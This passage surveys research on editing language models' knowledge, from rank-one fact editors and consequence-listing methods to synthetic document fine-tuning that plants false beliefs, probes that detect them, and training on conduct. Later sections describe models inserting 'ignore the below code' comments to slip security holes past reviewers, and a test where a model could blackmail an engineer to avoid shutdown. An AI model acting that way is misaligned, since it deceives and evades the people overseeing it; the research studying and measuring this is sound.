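Their editor, KELE, provides a more direct test. It searches for the value vector v* as ROME does, but adds a penalty whenever the old object ranks too high among the possible next tokens. In GPT-J, this raised multi-hop accuracy from 14.6% to 24.0% and cut the share of old answers from 18.4% to 13.0%. In GPT-2 XL, accuracy rose only from 10.3% to 12.0%. On CounterFact, KELE's locality in GPT-J was about 2.5 points below ROME's.

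Some of the gain may come from the choice of layer, since KELE edited layer 12 of GPT-J on this test, while ROME apparently kept its default, a much earlier layer. But when Zhang, Fang and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, GPT-J did best at a mild setting, which suggests the penalty helps somewhat.

Even so, the old fact explains only a minority of the failures. With ROME, 14.6% of the answers were correct and 18.4% matched the old fact, so about two thirds were neither. Old answers were also a minority of the failures on RippleEdits.

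### Facts that models never learn to combine

Some failures would occur even if an edit worked perfectly, because models often can't combine two unedited facts. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested this with 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, an employer and other attributes, plus one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question might ask when someone's friend was born.

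Karmim and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of all these people. For one group, the training text also contained statements that combined two facts. A second group had only the separate biographies. The researchers then trained the models to answer two-hop questions about some members of the first group and tested them on the rest of the first group. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 Small with different kinds of extra text.

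| Extra text about the first group | First group: one hop | First group: two hops | Second group: one hop | Second group: two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts, written as triples | 97 | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Combined facts, friend named | 96 | 2 | 89 | 2 |
| Combined facts, friend not named | 83 | 54 | 75 | 1 |
| Both kinds of combined fact, as sentences and triples | 99 | 76 | 82 | 1 |

A model that gets 97% of the single facts right may therefore fail almost every question that combines two of them. Suitable training raises accuracy on these questions to 76% for people who have already appeared in combined statements, but accuracy for other people never rises above 2%. Models with up to 774 million weights had the same problem in the baseline tests, and none of the models learned to chain three facts.

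In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation based on an eight-layer model they trained on symbolic facts. The model could chain two facts if it had already used the second one in other two-hop examples, but it always failed if it had seen the second fact only on its own.

When such a model recalls a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn it into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the intermediate answer, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they never learned to do. To test this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues fitted a linear function from layer 5 to the final layer. It fitted almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers also have to look up a fact. When the researchers trained the upper layers to look up the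 missing facts from internal vectors, two-hop accuracy improved substantially.

This gives a second reason edits to the second hop do so badly. The model's upper layers have not been trained to use the newly edited fact as a second step. The same would apply to a new rule about birds, however well the model has learned that sparrows are birds.

A looped design, which runs the same layers twice, might solve the problem by letting the second step use the same weights as the first. It worked for Zhang, Wang and colleagues. But Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, report that a looped transformer answered almost no questions whose intermediate entity was missing from the two-hop training examples. Two versions of their own looped design answered nearly all of these questions when trained only on the answers. When they trained the design to predict every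 token, as is normal for language models, its accuracy rose and then fell.

Models trained on ordinary text do better with familiar facts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three models with 1 billion to 1.7 billion weights on 20 chains of facts, such as Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. The models could answer nearly every step on its own, and 11 to 12 of the 20 full questions in their first wording. A typical mistake was to stop halfway and answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Because these chains are famous, a model may have seen the beginning and end together in training, so the scores could overstate how well it combines facts.

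More training helps only slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on two-hop questions about birth years, with all the facts in the prompt. Even the largest models tested, which had 8 billion weights and were trained on 1 trillion tokens of text, could barely answer them. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that ability.

All these tests require the model to answer immediately. If it writes out the steps first, the intermediate answer becomes text that the early layers can process. Zhang, Fang and colleagues compared the two ways of answering in GPT-J, both with worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of multi-hop questions for which the model gave the new, correct answer and the percentage for which it gave the old one.

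| GPT-J | Answer only: new | Answer only: old | Steps first: new | Steps first: old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4.6 | 22.0 | 8.9 | 55.5 |
| ROME | 8.7 | 13.6 | 27.5 | 28.7 |
| KELE | 15.4 | 10.4 | 43.2 | 19.5 |

When the ROME-edited model wrote out its steps, its accuracy tripled, but it also gave the old answer twice as often. Writing out the steps helps the model reason from whichever fact it recalls, and after a ROME edit it often still recalls the old one.

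## Methods that edit the consequences together with the fact

After an ordinary edit, the model itself has to work out the consequences of the new fact, and it often fails. Some newer editing methods include some of these consequences in the edit. ChainEdit and Joint Neighbourhood Optimisation list the consequences of a fact and write them into the weights along with it. PropMEND trains a second network to turn one fact into an update that also helps the model answer questions about the fact's consequences.

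### From one edit to a chain of edits

*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gets its logical rules from Wikidata. For each relation, such as nationality, a program samples 10,000 triples and looks for other routes through the database from the subject to the object. People often have the nationality of the country where they were born, so "born in" followed by "city of" becomes a candidate rule for nationality. The search also covers reversed relations and three-step routes, and it produced 3,120 candidates.

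A language model then rates each candidate rule as true, usually true, sometimes true, false or uncertain. ChainEdit keeps only the rules rated true or usually true, which leaves about 180.

In the paper's worked example, the model has Rose as Alice's mother, and an edit makes a man called Carol her father. ChainEdit then works as follows:

1. It finds a rule triggered by "father": a person's mother is their father's spouse.
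2. It fills in the names, so Alice's mother should be Carol's spouse.
3. It asks the model to complete "The spouse of Carol is", and the model answers "Mary".
4. It passes (Alice, father, Carol) and (Alice, mother, Mary) to an ordinary editor such as MEMIT, which writes both into the weights as one batch.

Dong and colleagues tested this on the RippleEdits questions about popular subjects, restoring the original model after each edit. In the table, compositionality combines the benchmark's two compositionality tests, and the last two columns measure locality.

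| Llama 3 8B, % correct | Reliability | Logical generalisation | Compositionality | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 18.6 | 34.3 | 38.0 | 31.2 |
| MEMIT with ChainEdit | 90.0 | 58.7 | 37.4 | 41.9 | 37.0 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 98.8 | 19.3 | 33.2 | 40.1 | 35.3 |
| MEMIT-Merge with ChainEdit | 98.2 | 61.5 | 39.5 | 39.6 | 33.0 |
| LoRA | 100.0 | 23.7 | 41.7 | 45.6 | 28.1 |
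| LoRA with ChainEdit | 99.9 | 65.7 | 51.0 | 48.2 | 33.0 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of more than 30% in logical generalisation. The gain is in percentage points and ranged from 34 to 46 across two models and four editors. Missing background knowledge doesn't explain the low scores without ChainEdit, because MEMIT-Merge alone reached only 33.1% even when the researchers put the linking fact in the prompt.

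MEMIT lost almost ten points of reliability because the edits to Alice's father and mother have the same subject, and so nearly the same key. The weight matrix can't return two different values for one key, so MEMIT produces a compromise between them. MEMIT-Merge, a version designed for editing several facts about one subject, avoids most of the loss.

The loss of locality looks small in this table, but it was larger with fine-tuning. The paper's main results show relation specificity on Llama rising from 39.8% to 60.2% when ChainEdit is added to fine-tuning. But the row for fine-tuning alone is almost identical to the row for MEMIT-Merge, so it may be a copying error. On a version of the test limited to questions for which the model has the background knowledge, relation specificity fell from 69.3% to 47.5%. With batches of 100 edits on the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, adding ChainEdit to fine-tuning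 cut preservation from 24.4% to 11.6%.

Dong and colleagues mined rules for the relations that RippleEdits uses, so many of the test questions probably ask for facts that ChainEdit has just inserted, such as who Alice's mother is. The higher score therefore mostly shows that the list of inserted facts covers the questions and that the model retains the edits. It is weak evidence that the model draws more conclusions on its own.

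Having the model rate the rules helped less than Dong and colleagues suggest. They compared the rated rules with an equally large set chosen only by frequency. On Qwen, the rated rules raised logical generalisation from 53.0% to 60.0% with MEMIT-Merge, but by less than two points with the other three editors.

### Planning the new values together

Huang and colleagues measured key similarity and found that nearby facts can help or harm each other. They designed an editor, Joint Neighbourhood Optimisation (JNO), to deal with both effects. It uses ChainEdit's procedure to list facts that should change, and adds a list of facts about the same subject that should not. If an edit moves the basketball player LeBron James from Cleveland to Los Angeles, his home arena should change, but his nationality and the team that drafted him should stay the same.

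MEMIT searches for the value vector of each new fact separately. JNO searches for all of them at once, by minimising

L = Σ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + 1.2 Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + 0.9 Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

Here kᵢ is the key of fact i, vᵢ its planned value and oᵢ its new answer. The log-probability term is small when each value leads the model to the right answer. The term with dᵢ keeps each value close to the matrix W's current output. Its penalty is larger when kᵢ resembles the key of a fact that should not change, because dᵢ is the highest cosine similarity between kᵢ and any such key. The term with sᵢⱼ pulls two values together when their keys are close, since sᵢⱼ is roughly one divided by the squared distance between the keys.

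That last term is there because one matrix has to produce all the values. If two keys are 0.1 apart and their values are 10 apart, the matrix has to magnify the difference a hundredfold. An update that large is more likely to disturb other facts. Huang and colleagues describe the method as pressure-aware because they call the two demands, coordinating the changes and protecting the rest, "pressures".

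JNO then checks the planned values before changing the weights. A fact fails the check if the average negative log-probability of its answer's tokens is above 1.4, which corresponds to a typical token probability below about 25%. JNO rejects the whole edit if the main fact fails or if more than one of its listed consequences does. On Llama 3 8B, it rejected 31 of 839 edits. For the rest, it writes the values with an update like AlphaEdit's.

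The next table shows results after all 839 edits, made in batches of ten and left in the model. Every editor received the same lists of related facts.

| Llama 3 8B, % correct | Reliability | Logical generalisation | Compositionality | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| AlphaEdit with ChainEdit | 98.9 | 62.7 | 47.5 | 55.6 | 47.3 |
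| JNO without refusals | 98.9 | 66.4 | 52.5 | 66.5 | 57.2 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

JNO improved both the spread of edits and locality, but reliability fell by about three points because a refused edit counts as a failure. Refusing fewer than 4% of the edits raised logical generalisation by almost six points. Huang and colleagues explain that a bad edit in a sequence also affects the edits made after it.

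They also tested whether the lists alone were enough, this time using MEMIT's update. Editing only the main fact gave a logical generalisation score of 58.5%. Adding both lists without joint planning gave 61.6%, and adding them with joint planning gave 69.7%. Relation specificity in the same three conditions was 43.8%, 46.5% and 69.2%. On this evidence, planning the values jointly matters much more than listing the facts.

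These results are hard to reconcile with those of Dong and colleagues. Listing consequences raised scores by about 40 points in their tests and by three in these. MEMIT's starting score was 18.6% in one paper and 58.5% in the other, on the same part of the benchmark and with models of the same size. The test that produced the higher score left the edits in the model, which should have lowered it, so the test procedure doesn't explain the gap. Both papers found that listing consequences helps, but how much remains uncertain.

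### Training an editor on consequences

*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) needs no list at the time of the edit. It uses the same kind of auxiliary network as MEND, but trains it on multi-hop questions instead of reworded ones.

In training, PropMEND takes a sentence such as one announcing that Keir Starmer has become the British prime minister. It computes the gradient that would make the model more likely to write that sentence, and the auxiliary network transforms the gradient into an update. It then asks the updated model questions such as when the prime minister was born, and adjusts the auxiliary network to reduce

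L = −(1/P) Σ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ)

where the P questions qᵢ have the right answers aᵢ. A separate term penalises changes to unrelated outputs, as in MEND. After training on thousands of facts, the network can process a new one without any questions. It also doesn't need new text for each edit, which fine-tuning on generated text does.

The results depend mostly on the choice of training questions. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller version on reworded questions instead, its accuracy on multi-hop questions fell from 56.7% to 10.6%.

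They also found that in about 32% of RippleEdits' test questions, the answer appears in the edit itself, so a model can be right just by repeating it. This is true of every question on subject aliasing and the second type of compositionality, which makes high scores on those criteria less impressive for all editors.

Liu and colleagues therefore scored the other questions separately, using a Llama model with 1 billion weights. On consequences whose answers don't appear in the edit, the model scored 9.2% without an edit, 12.7% with MEMIT and 22.4% with PropMEND. Putting the fact in the prompt also gave 22.4%. On questions whose answers should have stayed the same, PropMEND raised the score from 27.7% to 35.4%. Inserting one fact shouldn't make a model better at unrelated questions, so PropMEND's training probably also taught it something about questions of this kind. That may also explain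 part of the gain on consequences.

### Entities and relations not seen in training

Many RippleEdits questions concern obscure people, so Liu and colleagues built another benchmark, Controlled RippleEdit, from well-known entities. Each edit describes an invented person or company linked to three real entities. Adam Jacobson, for example, was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The model must then name the currency of the country where he was born.

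The invented names in the test are always new to the editor. The columns show whether the real entities (such as South Korea) and the relations (such as currency) appeared in the editor's training.

| Qwen2.5 1.5B, % correct | Both seen | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
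| PropMEND, scaled up | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| Fact in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

PropMEND matches the prompt on familiar material, but it loses nearly half its accuracy when either the entities or the relations are new, and almost three quarters when both are. The scaled-up version has an editing network of 3.4 billion weights instead of 163 million, and was trained on 30,000 examples instead of 4,000. It answered nearly all the familiar questions correctly but gained only 0.1 points when both the entities and the relations were new. The network seems to have learned to connect particular kinds of facts much more than it learned to follow consequences in general.

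Even the 17.7% may be slightly too high, because one of the new relations, the name of a language's script, is almost the same as one of the training relations, a language's writing system.

Liu and colleagues measured locality by asking the simple version of each question, such as what the currency of the United States is. PropMEND raised accuracy from 91.2% to 93.6% when the entities and relations were familiar, but lowered it from 89.9% to 83.0% when the entities were new and from 91.1% to 85.8% when both entities and relations were new.

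Once the editor was trained, making 50 edits and answering the questions took about 163 seconds, compared with 1,120 for MEMIT. But the editing network can be as large as the model it edits, and Liu and colleagues tested only one edit at a time. In preliminary tests, edited models also got worse at writing long answers.

### Can anyone list the consequences of a rule?

Listing an edit's consequences works best when they are few and easy to derive. JNO's reliability hardly fell as the lists grew to 20 facts per edit, while MEMIT's and AlphaEdit's dropped clearly beyond eight. When Huang and colleagues added consequences two steps from the edited fact, logical generalisation rose only from 69.7% to 70.3%, while the time per edit rose from 6.3 to 10.5 seconds.

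A rule has a long or even endless list of consequences. "No bird can fly" covers about 11,000 species, and a formula applies to endless sets of numbers. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits may grow exponentially as they add rules. If every new fact triggered three more, five rounds would add 363 facts to the original edit. The researchers suggest ranking the rules or limiting when each one applies.

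Huang and colleagues also point out that, however the facts are ranked, two edited models can agree on every listed fact and disagree on one that isn't listed, so a finite list can't guarantee the right answer for the rest. A list might still work in practice, because the keys for unlisted species may resemble those for listed ones. To find out, researchers would have to edit some species and test others. Huang and colleagues recommend holding out facts in this way, but they have only studied edits to particular facts.

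The editor also writes wrong inferences into the weights as firmly as right ones. If Carol's wife is Alice's stepmother, ChainEdit replaces Alice's real mother with her. If the model has the wrong wife for Carol, ChainEdit writes that mistake into the weights too. Some of the mined rules that Moteu Ngoli and colleagues used to write benchmark questions were poor, but a poor rule damages the model in ChainEdit rather than just spoiling a question.

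Some rules also allow more than one conclusion. If an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, either could take the other's father. ChainEdit can record both options and leave the choice to a user or another program. It has no good way to handle exceptions, because it keeps only rules that hold in most cases. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss rules that hold only under certain conditions.

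JNO's refusals don't screen out false inferences, because its check tests only whether the planned values would make the model give the listed answers, not whether those answers are true. Huang and colleagues had a language model audit 200 of their lists for RippleEdits, and it judged 95.1% of the listed consequences valid. At that rate, if errors were independent, a list of 20 consequences would be entirely right only about 37% of the time, and a list of 11,000 would contain about 540 errors.

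They also replaced some of the listed facts with wrong ones. With 10% replaced, logical generalisation fell from 72.1% to 70.4%, and with 30% replaced it fell to 64.8%. Preservation fell more, from 63.8% to 53.5%. The method therefore tolerates some errors, but these scores don't show how often the model repeated the false facts.

### What thousands of edits do to a model

Listing consequences also multiplies the number of edits, and many edits can damage a model in ways that the usual tests miss. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, after 1,000 edits. Three of the five pairings of model and editor fell to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Qwen2.5 7B edited with AlphaEdit, for example, fell from 62.8% to 27.5%. Every edit still succeeded, and locality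 looked normal.

MEMIT lowered the same Qwen model's exam score only slightly, to 60.5%. But the model's accuracy at choosing between conflicting documents about facts that Anand had not edited fell from 59.2% to 45.4%. Anand estimated the covariance of the keys from a smaller sample than usual, which may have made AlphaEdit and MEMIT more harmful. Even so, 1,000 edits is a small number for this approach, because 100 facts with nine consequences each already require that many.

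Making all the edits at once does much less damage than making them in sequence. On Llama 3 8B, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, while a single joint batch still worked at 10,000. They trace the difference to the size of the accumulated weight change. The upper limit on that size grows in proportion to the number of edits for MEMIT, logarithmically for methods that, like AlphaEdit, take earlier edits into account, and not at all for a joint batch.

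They then derived a way to make edits one at a time and end up with the same weights as the batch. With some rearrangement, their update for a new key k and value v is

Wⱼ₊₁ = Wⱼ + λ(v − Wⱼk)kᵀAⱼ₊₁⁻¹, where Aⱼ₊₁ = Aⱼ + λkkᵀ

The matrix A summarises the keys of the old knowledge and of every edit so far, and λ sets the weight given to the new facts. When MEMIT makes edits in sequence, it leaves the earlier ones out of A. The equivalence is exact in theory, although rounding errors can build up over many steps.

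*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links a model's general abilities to the directions in which its original weight matrices stretch vectors most, and finds that repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions. The paper proposes another remedy, REVIVE, which protects them. In tests of up to 20,000 edits, REVIVE largely preserved general abilities.

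So the number of edits alone may not rule out listing every species of bird. But the batch of 10,000 edits came from CounterFact, where most edits concern unrelated subjects with dissimilar keys. Thousands of edits about birds would have similar keys, and exceptions such as the penguin would need different values. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who applied all 839 RippleEdits changes and their listed consequences in one batch. Planning the values jointly raised logical generalisation from 55.1% to 65.2% and relation specificity from 41.2% to 65.4%, but each list concerned one particular fact.

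### Trials on general rules

Researchers have tested ChainEdit and JNO only on fact triples, and PropMEND only on statements about particular people, companies and other things. Redundant Editing and MCircKE, which try to make a new fact usable in multi-hop questions, have also been tested only on individual facts. ChainEdit and JNO use general rules only to derive facts, and don't change the rules.

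Researchers have tested two editors on general rules. Wang and colleagues tested DMLE on mathematics and physics, and Rule-Transfer Editing's developers tested it on law, medicine and history. Neither method lists every instance of a rule. Rule-Transfer Editing trains on instances of other rules, much as PropMEND trains on consequences of other facts. PropMEND could also be trained on rules and their instances, but its results on new entities and relations suggest that it would perform poorly on kinds of rule that were not in its training.

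## Training on many documents instead of editing one place

Nobody can list every consequence of a general rule, which limits ChainEdit and other editors that write consequences into the weights. Researchers can instead train the model on a large amount of text written as if the new claim were true. Models first learn about birds and football clubs from ordinary text, without a list of consequences.

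Fine-tuning on a single new sentence did badly in several earlier tests, such as ConceptEdit. The methods below also use fine-tuning, but on many different texts for each claim.

### Training a model on its own deductions

In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) set two goals for a language model, coherence and completeness. A model is coherent if the statements it gives a high probability are logically compatible, and complete if it also gives a high probability to whatever those statements imply. A model with both properties is closed under deduction, like the set of beliefs K in the AGM theory.

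Their method tries to bring a model closer to this ideal in three steps:

1. Choose some seed text. This can be a fact from a trusted source, new information from a user, or something the model wrote itself.
2. Have the model write further text that the seed implies or contradicts. From the seed "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", it might write "The UK is famous for country music", along with a question about where country music began and the answer.
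3. Pick out a consistent set of these texts and fine-tune the model on it.

The model therefore works out the consequences before training, when it can write at length, and has less to work out when answering a question. As with ChainEdit, training can put bad inferences into the weights along with good ones. Even the inference in the example is likely but not certain, because a kind of music can begin in a country that never becomes famous for it.

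Later researchers moved from single statements and questions to whole documents.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning step by step

In April 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report on this approach called *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. Wang, Griffin and colleagues wanted to give models false beliefs for safety, for example by replacing their knowledge of how to make the poison ricin with wrong instructions. They use "belief" to mean only that the model behaves consistently with a claim in a wide range of contexts.

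One of their test claims is that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The method, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), works as follows:

1. The researchers describe in detail a world where the claim is true, and a language model reduces this description to a set of key facts.
2. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles, and thinks of several specific documents of each type.
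3. It writes the documents, then criticises and revises them.
4. The researchers fine-tune the target model on the documents as if they were ordinary training text. The usual number is 40,000 documents, or about 20 million tokens.

Hase and colleagues pointed out that an edit can be compatible with many possible worlds, and the first step addresses this problem. Another test claim is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. It isn't obvious whether this makes the Earth's year longer, and under a strict inverse cube law planets would have no stable orbits. The description can specify the answers to such questions, but someone still has to decide on them.

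Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the documents made a large difference. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the description, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

### Comparing documents, prompts and AlphaEdit

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit on 24 false claims, using Meta's Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion weights. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive versions of a standing instruction for each claim, and the researchers kept the best one. For AlphaEdit, they split the description of the false world into single-sentence facts and edited those.

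They tested whether each model used the claim in distant contexts and whether it kept to the claim under challenge.

| Test | Example for the 450°F claim |
|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven |
| Indirect consequence | Describe the temperature safety rules in a commercial bakery |
| Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment |
| Self-scrutiny | Answer from first principles, after a warning that recent training included something false |
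| Critique | Find what is false in a text that recommends 450°F |
| Debate | Discuss the claim over four turns with a model that argues against it |

On the first three tests, SDF and prompting both led the model to use most of the claims, while AlphaEdit largely failed. One false claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to improve a trading program, the SDF model built this theory into its plan. The AlphaEdit model proposed a more conventional alert system that didn't use the theory.

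When challenged, prompted models often gave up the claim, whereas SDF models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. This persistence is useful if the new claim is a real change in the law, but a drawback if the claim is a mistake that a user is trying to correct.

Longer reasoning rarely brought back the old answer either. Slocum and colleagues had a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering, and told it to look for contradictions. It changed its answer partway through in at most 10% of cases. In GPT-J edited with ROME, by contrast, writing out the steps had doubled how often the model gave the old answer.

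The new beliefs also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. Qin and colleagues had found that ROME and MEMIT edits in one language mostly did not carry over to another. Among models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, larger ones showed the new beliefs at least as strongly as smaller ones.

Claude classified each answer as fitting the false claim or the true one, and the researchers discarded unclear answers. They also wrote their own tests, so the results can't be compared directly with scores from RippleEdits or MQuAKE. The comparison is not independent of Anthropic's report either, since Rowan Wang and Samuel Marks worked on both. They had developed SDF on the same Llama model, and some other models scored about 20 points lower on two of the measures.

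### Looking for the belief inside the model

A model might act as if a claim were true while still representing it as false. Slocum and colleagues checked for this with linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal vectors to sort statements into true and false. They trained the probes on 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied them to the new claims. After either SDF or prompting, the probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false.

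But passing this test is weak evidence of a lasting change, because prompted models also pass it and then give up the claim in a debate. The researchers built a harder test. They put 20 false and 20 true claims into an 8-billion-weight Llama model and included 20 unedited facts for comparison. They then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probe identified most of the false claims, but it missed all the false events set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set shortly before.

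Even if a probe detects a claim, the model may still believe it. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, as its title suggests, takes measurement to be the main difficulty.

The same post, which repeats some of Anthropic's experiments, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that a tester could simply check.

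### Claims that failed to take hold

The less plausible a claim was, the less firmly it took hold. Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims into four groups.

| Kind of claim | Example | Result of SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Withstood challenge, and the harder probe missed every case |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Withstood challenge, and the harder probe missed three of five |
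| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly withstood challenge, but the harder probe detected it |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under scrutiny, and the harder probe detected it |

The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted success well, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

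Gravity is the case most like editing a formula. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But the model still had the old rule, because when asked to criticise a text that stated the inverse cube law, it identified the law as false. Wang and colleagues found the same inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

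Their report includes another false rule, that human reviewers never read code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". When shown both versions of the rule, the model could tell that this one was false. Yet when the researchers instructed it to hide security holes in its code, it sometimes added such comments. Stating the rule in the prompt had the same effect, so this result doesn't favour SDF over prompting.

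Anthropic's report leaves unclear whether rules are difficult because they are general or because these particular ones are absurd. Its general claims about baking, gravity and arithmetic that varies by location are all in the least plausible group, while its more plausible claims are single events. The subtle falsehoods in the later paper help separate these two explanations. The claim about Roman concrete is general, and claims of this kind mostly survived challenge, which suggests that implausibility is the bigger obstacle. However, the only claims to escape the harder probe were single events.

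On this evidence, a new penalty for drink-driving would be a good candidate for SDF. "No bird can fly" contradicts basic knowledge, so SDF would probably have the same result as it did with the law of gravity. An exception for penguins is more plausible, but neither paper tests whether a model can learn a new rule and keep its exceptions.

### What makes the change spread

Variety in the documents seems to matter most. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. At the lowest setting, all the documents were paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about the claim as well as the other models did, but used it much less when reasoning about indirect consequences. Because the number of documents stayed the same, this is stronger evidence about the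 cause than a comparison between editing methods.

The size of the change to the weights matters less. SDF normally uses LoRA additions of rank 64. With rank 1, it did much worse after one pass through the documents but did well after ten. ROME's update is also rank 1, although ROME changes a single matrix and LoRA usually changes many.

AlphaEdit didn't improve consistently when the researchers gave it more rewordings of each fact. This comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is built for facts with a short subject and object. One of the false claims was that Kansas voters narrowly passed an abortion amendment in 2022, when they actually rejected it, and a sentence about the invented margin doesn't split neatly into a short subject and object. AlphaEdit's failure on such claims is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a simple fact such as Messi's club.

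SDF doesn't seem to work by persuading the model with good evidence. It made no difference whether the documents were attributed to well-known people and institutions, to invented sources, or to no one. The researchers also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. Only training on conversations in which the model was told to pretend prevented the belief across all four groups. These results support Hase and colleagues' doubts about whether training leads a model to revise its beliefs rationally.

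### General principles of conduct

Developers also want to change general rules about how a model acts, such as a rule against deceiving the people it works for. These differ from factual rules like "All birds can fly," which are true or false, as are their instances. Training on conduct aims to change how often a model does something, and a model can state a principle correctly while breaking it.

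*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this using fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working on its own with access to email could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training, averaged over three such tests.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
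| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations are quite unlike the tests, because the user has the dilemma and the model neither uses tools nor takes any action. Training on these conversations matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

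The two kinds of training differed more in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests didn't reduce misconduct in the audits, while the model trained on advice did best overall. A developer who looked only at the original tests would have thought the two kinds of training equally good.

The reasons in the training answers mattered. When preparing the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, misconduct rose to 19%.

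Kutasov and colleagues also used SDF with documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. In a separate experiment, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good responses. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to behave better, so they hadn't merely memorised it. But their answers about what Claude believes differed somewhat from their answers about what they themselves believe.

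Documents can also affect what a model learns from later examples. Anthropic reports that two models fine-tuned on the same examples of good behaviour can adopt different values if they were first trained on different written specifications. One example of good behaviour is consistent with many rules, and the earlier training seems to influence which of them the model learns. The legal and programming tests showed that training on a rule's wording often isn't enough to make a model apply it, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles and examples together works best.

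*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the first attempt also generalized poorly and the better training sets came from repeated trial and error on older models. Good conduct can carry over to very different situations, but developers can't assume that it will.

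This evidence doesn't show that a factual rule would spread as well as advice about ethics. A rule that birds can't fly, for example, would have to override thousands of sentences about sparrows in flight, whereas ethical advice doesn't contradict those sentences.

### Unintended spread and cost

Training on many documents about one subject can make a model mention that subject too often. After Slocum and colleagues trained a model on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, the model brought up the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy.

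They reduced this by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and by starting each synthetic document with a tag that the model was given as input but not trained to produce. The tag signals that the subject is coming, so the model is less likely to raise it when there is no tag. These steps removed much of the problem and weakened the belief only a little, although the model still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before training.

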